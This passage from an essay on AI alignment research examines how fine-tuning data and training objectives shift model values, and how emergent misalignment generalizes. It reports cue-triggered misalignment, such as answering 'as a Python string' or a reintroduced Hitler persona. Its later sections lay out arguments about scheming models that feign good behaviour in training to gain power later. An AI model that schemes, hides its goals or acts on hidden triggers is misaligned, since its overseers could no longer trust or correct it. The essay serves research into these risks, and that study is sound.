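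Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly, and the dataset determined the direction. The team compared WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI model, with Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. Both are meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular opinions. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. When Llama-3-3B trained on WildChat, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak after 9% of training. Training on Alpaca instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

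Preference optimization on two standard datasets usually had less effect. The likely reason is that the better and worse answers in most pairs took similar stances and differed mainly in style. Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows why this matters. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the prompt $x$, its loss is

$$-\log S\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

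where $S(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the start and $\beta$ is a constant. At the first step, the loss pushes up the log-probability of the preferred answer exactly as hard as it pushes down that of the rejected one. If both answers support immigration, these pushes largely cancel as far as the stance is concerned.

Some of the resulting drift was sizeable, although Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal. On one of the standard datasets, support for climate action rose by 20 points with one method and 27 with another. A model's stance can therefore shift even when the stances within each pair are similar.

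### The same preferences under different objectives

To see whether the training method matters when the preferences are clear, the team built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. They trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others the opposing ones, and compared DPO with PPO and SimPO. PPO trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then rewards the language model for answers that score well and penalizes it for moving away from its starting behaviour. SimPO trains directly on the pairs of answers, without a comparison to the starting model, and requires the preferred answer to score higher by a fixed margin.

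The table gives the change in the probability of the preferred stance for Llama-3-3B, averaged over the 11 topics, in percentage points.

| Earlier supervised data | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| WildChat | Oppose | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Alpaca | Support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | +36 | +27 | +2 |

Choosing DPO or PPO made a large difference even with the same preference data. DPO changed opinions far more than PPO in models trained on WildChat, but PPO produced the larger shift towards opposition in models trained on Alpaca. The effect of each method therefore seems to depend on the starting weights. This contrast needs checking, because the paper reports identical changes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B after Alpaca training, and at least one set is probably a mistake.

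Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect on the WildChat models to its penalty for departing from the starting behaviour, and weakening the penalty did allow larger shifts. They also argue that DPO strengthens stances a model already favours more easily than it reverses them. The averages provide little evidence for this, because DPO moved the WildChat models slightly further towards opposition, which they had rarely expressed before, than towards support. But support started higher, so it had less room to rise.

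A bigger problem is that the learning rate for DPO was 20 times that for PPO and SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues took each method's settings from earlier recommendations, so the comparison reflects how developers use these methods, but it cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of the learning rate. It also provides no evidence about the effects of SGD, Adam or Muon, because PPO, DPO and SimPO are objectives, which any of those optimizers could in principle minimize.

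Evidence from much larger models also suggests that supervised fine-tuning is important. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had further training such as reinforcement learning, with versions that received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The two versions of each model had similar results on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, cheating on a programming task and a sample of real user prompts. The researchers do not extend the conclusion to other model families. Because both versions shared the same pretraining and supervised data, the experiment cannot show how much each of these contributed to the results.

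### Refinement without gradients

A change in how training computes its steps can affect how firmly a safety disposition holds. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of safety training with SGD, followed by ten steps of zeroth-order optimization, which needs no gradients. This method picks a random direction $v$ in weight space, measures the loss a short way along it on either side, and estimates the gradient as

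$$\frac{L(\theta+\beta v)-L(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

where $\beta$ sets the distance. Averaged over random directions, the estimate follows the gradient of a smoothed loss, meaning the average loss over a neighbourhood of the current weights. Training on the smoothed loss favours weights that still work after small disturbances.

For a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac12hw^2$, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\rho$ to $w$ raises the average loss by $\tfrac12h\rho^2$. With $\rho=0.1$, the increase is 0.005 if the curvature $h$ is 1 and 0.5 if it is 100. Both minima have zero loss without noise, so the ordinary loss doesn't distinguish between them, but the loss averaged over the noise is lower at the flatter one.

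The researchers tested the model after reducing its weights to 4-bit precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run, and after adding noise to its weights or activations. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded on HarmBench, a standard safety test.

| Condition | After 100 SGD steps | After 10 more gradient-free steps |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0% | 6.7% |
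| 4-bit weights and activations | 14.7% | 14.0% |
| Strong weight noise | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Moderate activation noise | 15.3% | 14.4% |

The extra steps made no difference to the undisturbed model but helped under some disturbances. Extra training alone does not seem to explain the improvement, because a control model with 110 SGD steps had higher average rates of harmful answers under the disturbances. When the team applied the gradient-free steps only to the layers most sensitive to disturbance, the rate of harmful answers under strong weight noise fell to 10.7%. But with 4-bit weights, the rate was 9.0%, which was higher than when the team refined all layers.

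These effects are small, and Liu, Wu and colleagues give no error bars. If the test used 300 prompts, as the reported rates suggest, the improvement with 4-bit weights is seven fewer harmful answers. The lack of any gain under weight noise without layer selection is also some evidence against the theory, since weight noise is the disturbance that the smoothed loss most directly resembles.

The method could equally be classed as a change of update rule, because it replaces the gradient with an estimate and keeps the stated loss, or as a change of objective, because it effectively minimizes a different loss. Liu, Wu and colleagues did not test whether the refined model keeps its safety training better during later fine-tuning, which moves the weights in a consistent direction rather than at random.

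## Predicting how fine-tuned values extend to new situations

A developer who has fine-tuned one model and tested its behavior widely may want to know how the next model will behave after the same fine-tuning. How much of the earlier testing carries over depends on whether architecture, optimizer or data has the most influence on how models generalize.

If architecture mostly determined how models generalize values, findings from one model would apply to others of the same design. A developer could test one mixture-of-experts model thoroughly and expect similar models to extend the same examples in the same way, even if they were pretrained on different text. If the optimizer mattered most, findings would apply across architectures but only for one optimization recipe, so they would no longer hold after a switch from Adam to Muon. If data and starting weights mattered most, developers would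 need to measure each checkpoint separately, because more pretraining or a different round of post-training could change the outcome.

Architecture alone is not enough to predict how a model will extend fine-tuned values to new situations. Qwen-Coder-32B and the ordinary Qwen-32B share an architecture, but fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned only Qwen-Coder-32B. Prediction is even harder when an optimizer's effect reverses between architectures, as it did between ResNet-18 and ViT-S, because a developer then has to test the combination. Measuring every checkpoint would be manageable if a quick measurement before fine-tuning could show where the new behaviour will appear.

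### Distance from the training data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* proposes such a measurement. Li, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned six open models with 14 to 32 billion weights on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also ran each original model on the training prompts, recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt, and averaged them to get a centre $c$. For a new prompt with activations $h$, the distance from the training data is

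$$d=1-\frac{h\cdot c}{\|h\|\,\|c\|}$$

This is 0 when $h$ and $c$ point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular.

The new prompts were 822 real user requests that a model told to be evil could answer harmfully. After fine-tuning, another language model scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers, and the mean rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 over the 12 combinations. It was only −0.07 for the original models, so the pattern was not simply due to nearby prompts getting more harmful answers from any model.

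The correlation of −0.73 is between averages, because the team sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in bins of up to 20. If the relation is linear and the remaining variation is independent, the correlation across single prompts would be about −0.23, and distance would explain about 5% of the variance in their scores. Distance therefore predicts the average score for a kind of request much better than the score for any one answer. The team also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, which they could identify only after fine-tuning, though many other layers showed the same pattern.

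Part of the correlation may also come from how open-ended the prompts are. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, and Askin and colleagues found that prompts with more room for bad advice receive more of it. Insecure code provides a clearer test because distance from it had no such link with open-endedness. Four models trained on insecure code still showed a mean correlation of −0.75 on an unfiltered set of 2,000 prompts.

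When Li and colleagues changed only the format of the training data, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. For instance, they turned a question about donating blood into a request to complete a function that returns whether the donor is eligible. Misalignment fell even when they recast insecure code as advice, which is puzzling because that change should make the data more like ordinary questions.

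They also tested a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the difference between a model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers points in much the same direction whichever dataset caused the misalignment. If so, one detector or correction might work for all such models. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). In a Qwen model, even the same medical advice in its two formats gave directions with a cosine of only 0.46.

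A correction derived from one fine-tuned copy of a model can make another copy more misaligned. The copy of Olmo trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from its activations lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not give a model a general evil persona, because the link with distance largely disappeared when they instead prompted the original models to be evil. The average correlation was then −0.08, but it varied widely between models. It was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, where it was almost the same as after fine-tuning on insecure code. The evidence against a general evil persona is therefore clearer for some models than for others.

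### What distance leaves unexplained

Distance ranks prompts for one fine-tuned model. It does not predict how misaligned the model will be overall, so it could not have predicted which of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models would resist insecure code. It also does not explain why training on flawed code should make nearby answers malicious rather than careless.

Distance is also a poor predictor of how small changes in wording affect harm. Adding random tokens to the end of eight standard questions spread the harm scores for the same question over 52 to 74 points on average, depending on the model, but the correlations between distance and harm were only −0.06 to −0.12. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' harm scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. However, like Zhang and colleagues' prediction from activations, this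 method requires a model that has already gone through the harmful fine-tuning.

The activations depend on both architecture and pretraining, so the result does not separate those two sources. Li and colleagues did not compare optimizers either, and they used only supervised fine-tuning. Still, a checkpoint's own activations can help forecasters predict where a disposition will spread.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

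A standard test of a forecast can miss misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models in ways meant to prevent emergent misalignment, then asked them the usual questions with and without a cue that resembled the training data.

| Training | Model | Cue | Misaligned, plain question | Misaligned, with cue |
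|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Near 0 | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | The answer is for a class | Near 0 | 7.1% |

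Cues unrelated to code can also trigger misalignment. After GPT-4o was trained on a mix of safe recipes and poisonous fish recipes, 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to a user bored on a road trip.

Diluting the bad data or training on good data afterwards still helps. Ten thousand harmless chats brought the rate close to zero even with the cue. But passing a test of plain questions doesn't prove that the disposition has gone, since a model trained on 90% insecure code also passed.

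Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness. In this method, developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model will not generalize it. Dubiński and colleagues applied it to questions and answers that fit Hitler's biography, adding an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When trained without the instruction, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31% of the time if the test prompt used the training format. Training with the instruction largely stopped this in nine of ten runs, but restoring the instruction at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. Telling the model never to adopt an unexpected character also brought back the Hitler persona in many answers. An instruction in the test prompt seems to trigger the persona by resembling the training instruction, regardless of what it asks for.

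The one-step formula may explain this in the same way as Nief and colleagues' result with wolves, but Dubiński and colleagues did not measure how much the prompts had in common inside the model, and distance was a poor predictor of the effects of small changes in wording. The finding suggests that comparisons of optimizers or architectures should include tests with cues from the training context. An optimizer that appears to prevent misalignment may only have tied it more closely to that context, which a test without the cues would not reveal.

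### Surface features of the data

Researchers can also mistake a superficial property of the training data for a change in values. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to undo most of the misalignment, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice, which made the protection look lasting.

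The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. Without that check, a forecaster would have concluded that brief training on good data makes a model's values durable.

Rao and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of misalignment in the model's weights. Earlier work had reported that the LoRA weights change direction abruptly when misalignment sets in. They saw one such turn, about 200 steps into training, but the model's answers did not change at that point, and later phases showed only irregular swings. They do not conclude that emergent misalignment is unreal. They studied one model with eight test questions, few enough that chance could produce differences like those in Zhang and colleagues' learning-rate experiments.

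### Scheming and path dependence

Even well-designed tests might miss some dispositions. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines scheming as performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer and an honest model could give identical answers throughout training, so forecasts about scheming depend heavily on inductive bias. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands that it is in training, and is trained with standard methods.

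In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger argues that training will favour schemers by default. He makes the case separately for low path dependence, where similar training runs converge on essentially the same solution whatever happens early on, and for high path dependence, where the order in which a model learns things matters and runs can end at very different models.

Hubinger cites evidence for both high and low path dependence, and thought low slightly more likely. Copies of the language model BERT generalized differently after fine-tuning on the same data, which suggests high path dependence. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and random sampling tend to find similar functions, which suggests low path dependence, but Peleg and Hein's experiments have since weakened that evidence.

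Runs can vary, however, even when the optimizer introduces no bias. If 70% of the weights that fit the arithmetic assistant's data give the pleasing rule, drawing at random from those weights will produce a mixture of assistants without any training path. An optimizer can also introduce bias without making runs vary. In the two-weight model, sign descent always ends at the same point from the same start, and that point differs from gradient descent's. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how much runs vary and which outcome they tend towards.

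*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* argues that interventions early in training could be powerful if path dependence is high. If it is low, there is less reason to expect different developers' models to turn out differently, but also less hope of steering a model early. Even if ordinary training runs produce similar models, a deliberate early change might still work, because it could lead to an outcome that ordinary runs almost never reach.

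### The counting argument

The low-path-dependence case for scheming starts by comparing numbers of goals. In Carlsmith's version, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Performing well in training may be a good way to gain power later.
2. If it is, a very wide range of goals would lead a model to scheme, whereas the goals that produce equally good performance without scheming are much more specific.
3. So, unless something about training works against schemers, scheming deserves substantial probability.

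A model that wants only gold coins or paperclips could reason that it should behave well until it is free to pursue them, while an honest model has to want something close to what its developers intended. A stricter form of the argument leads to the conclusion that training will probably select a schemer, other things being equal. Carlsmith relies on the looser form above.

He has doubts about the first premise himself. Good behaviour might not stop training from changing a model's goals, and the chance of power later might not justify waiting. This premise depends more on a model's abilities and circumstances than on any inductive bias.

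Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute the other two steps. They answer the inference from "more" to "more likely" with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible problems. Each unseen problem could have any of 19,999 answers, so almost every function that fits the examples is wrong nearly everywhere else. The counting argument implies that the network should have failed on new sums, but it generalized. Networks can also represent functions that generalize badly, since researchers have deliberately trained image classifiers that fit their training data and do little better than chance on new images.

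The parallel refutes the version of the counting argument that counts functions. Several commenters replied that the argument should count weight settings instead, since simpler functions correspond to more of them. This is the idea behind the parameter-function map, and it predicts that networks generalize, so the parallel does not refute this version. But this version needs a new premise, that schemers occupy more of weight space than honest models that perform equally well. A list of possible goals cannot establish that premise, and nobody has measured whether it is true.

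The second premise also assumes that a model has a goal that one could swap for another without changing the model's planning ability. Belrose and Pope disagree. They think a trained network consists of many habits that different contexts activate, and that "goal" is a human summary of the resulting behaviour. In their example, a hospital planner generates many plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Searching harder would lead it to odd plans that fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room, rather than to blackmailing the hospital into cancelling surgery.

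This objection is strong against counting goals as if they were entries in a list, but weaker against the possibility of scheming, because a collection of habits could still include long-term planning. One commenter noted that the argument is about a model already capable of strategic deception, so evidence from simpler systems may not apply. For example, an agent in the video game CoinRun learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of training episodes fixed this, but that agent could not have pretended to want the coin.

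### The simplicity argument

Hubinger also compares how much information it takes to specify each kind of model. He assumes that honest models and schemers need the same world knowledge and planning ability, so they differ only in their goals. An honest model's goal must capture whatever the developers want, which may be complicated, while a schemer can have the simplest possible long-term goal.

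If every extra bit of description halves a model's prior probability, a schemer whose goal is 10 bits shorter is about 1,000 times as likely a priori as a model with the longer goal. Hubinger does not know the real difference in length. He suggests that developers could probably overcome a difference of 10 bits, but that 10,000 might require a fundamentally different way of training.

Carlsmith expects the saving to be small. Both schemers and honest models need detailed concepts of honesty and human values, so the saving is limited to how a schemer's goal refers to those concepts. A schemer also has to reason about its strategy, using computation that an honest model can use for the task. Carlsmith guesses that this extra computation outweighs the saving. Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doubts that training penalizes slowness much, because developers keep getting better results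 from larger models that compute more.

"Simple" has several meanings. *Inductive biases stick around* (Hubinger, 2019) argued that larger networks that fit their data perfectly can be simpler than smaller ones, since they often generalize better. A commenter objected that people use the word both for smooth functions and for functions with short descriptions. A tall square wave has a short description but is not smooth. The scheming argument depends on "simple" meaning that a function has a short description, but much of the evidence about neural networks, including some from Teney and colleagues, is about smoothness. The local learning coefficient, which enters the free energy trade-off, is a third measure of simplicity.

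Belrose and Pope make the same point. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives likely models short descriptions, calling schemers simple amounts to calling them likely. If it refers to the measured biases of networks, they think those biases disfavour schemers. Networks tend to learn functions that change slowly with their input, while a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it detects a subtle sign that it can escape. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

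That figure seems too confident, given how fine-tuned models behave. Asking GPT-4o for a Python string raised its rate of misaligned answers from almost zero to 22%, and a few random tokens could change harm scores by more than 50 points. Neither case involves scheming, but both show that a small cue can sharply change how a pretrained language model behaves. A bias toward smooth functions in small networks offers little protection against such changes. Carlsmith commented on the essay that if SGD's biases do work against schemers, that claim deserves a direct argument.

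### The argument from the training path

Hubinger's other argument is about how a model's goals change during training. Early on, the model acquires rough goals that usually agree with the intended one, such as reaching the right-hand side of the screen, where the coin normally is. It also learns about the world, including its own training. At some point, its understanding of what its developers want becomes more accurate than its rough goals, and training can improve performance by reducing that difference.

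Training could correct the goals piece by piece, or make the model care about whatever its developers want. Hubinger considers both slow, because every remaining error lowers performance. He thinks a much shorter change would be to extend the rough goals into the distant future. The model can then infer that it should please its developers for now, which improves its performance at once. After that, its goals no longer affect its behaviour in training, so there is no gradient to correct them.

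Carlsmith asks whether SGD could turn a model into a schemer in small steps that each improve performance. Caring slightly more about the future may not improve a model's performance until it cares enough to scheme. He also notes that before a model understands its training, SGD will select against any long-term goal that lowers its reward.

The two arguments depend on different facts about training:

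| Premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Schemers fill more of weight space than equally capable honest models | Architecture-driven bias |
| Training finds solutions roughly in proportion to that space | Little optimizer-driven bias |
| A model understands its training before its goals are right | The order of learning, and the data |
| Small steps towards long-term goals each improve performance | The path from the particular starting weights |
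| Goals stay fixed once scheming begins | How the optimizer moves among equally good solutions |

There is some evidence against the last premise. In Arditi and colleagues' small linear networks, SGD kept drifting among solutions that computed the same function. A schemer's goals could drift in the same way, in which case good behaviour would protect them poorly. The optimizer may also affect the order of learning, since SGD and Muon learn strong and weak features in different orders.

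Pretraining complicates both arguments. Fine-tuning starts from a language model that already has concepts of honesty and many tendencies learned from text, so a count over randomly drawn weights is little help in predicting where fine-tuning will end. The training path also starts from those pretrained weights, so the size of the change needed to produce an honest disposition might depend on the checkpoint.

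### Whether inductive bias is the right level

A commenter on *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* objected that inductive bias is too low-level a concept to apply to traits such as scheming, and this objection applies to all these arguments. Researchers usually use the concept for properties like smoothness or sparsity, and no one has shown how to translate "deceives its developers" into those terms. Daniel Tan, who wrote that research agenda, agreed, so he tries to avoid the term. He wants an empirical science that studies dispositions directly: which starting states make a disposition easier to learn, when it resists later training, and when a model learns a general policy instead of a narrow one. Its findings would still have to be consistent with theory about simpler cases.

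Quintin Pope had described the same gap in a review of papers on SGD's biases. One tool in those papers is the neural tangent kernel, the matrix $J(x')J(x)^\top$ from the one-step formula, which shows what a network can learn easily from its current weights. Pope wrote that, for an untrained network, it is easy to rank functions by how fast they vary but not by how much they would make the network like geese, for example. He suggested studying the kernels of pretrained language models instead, because pretraining has probably reorganized them around meaningful behaviour.

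Li and colleagues' distance is a crude step in that direction. It uses activations rather than derivatives, but it relates a disposition to features the model has already learned and doesn't require defining harm in terms of smoothness or description length.
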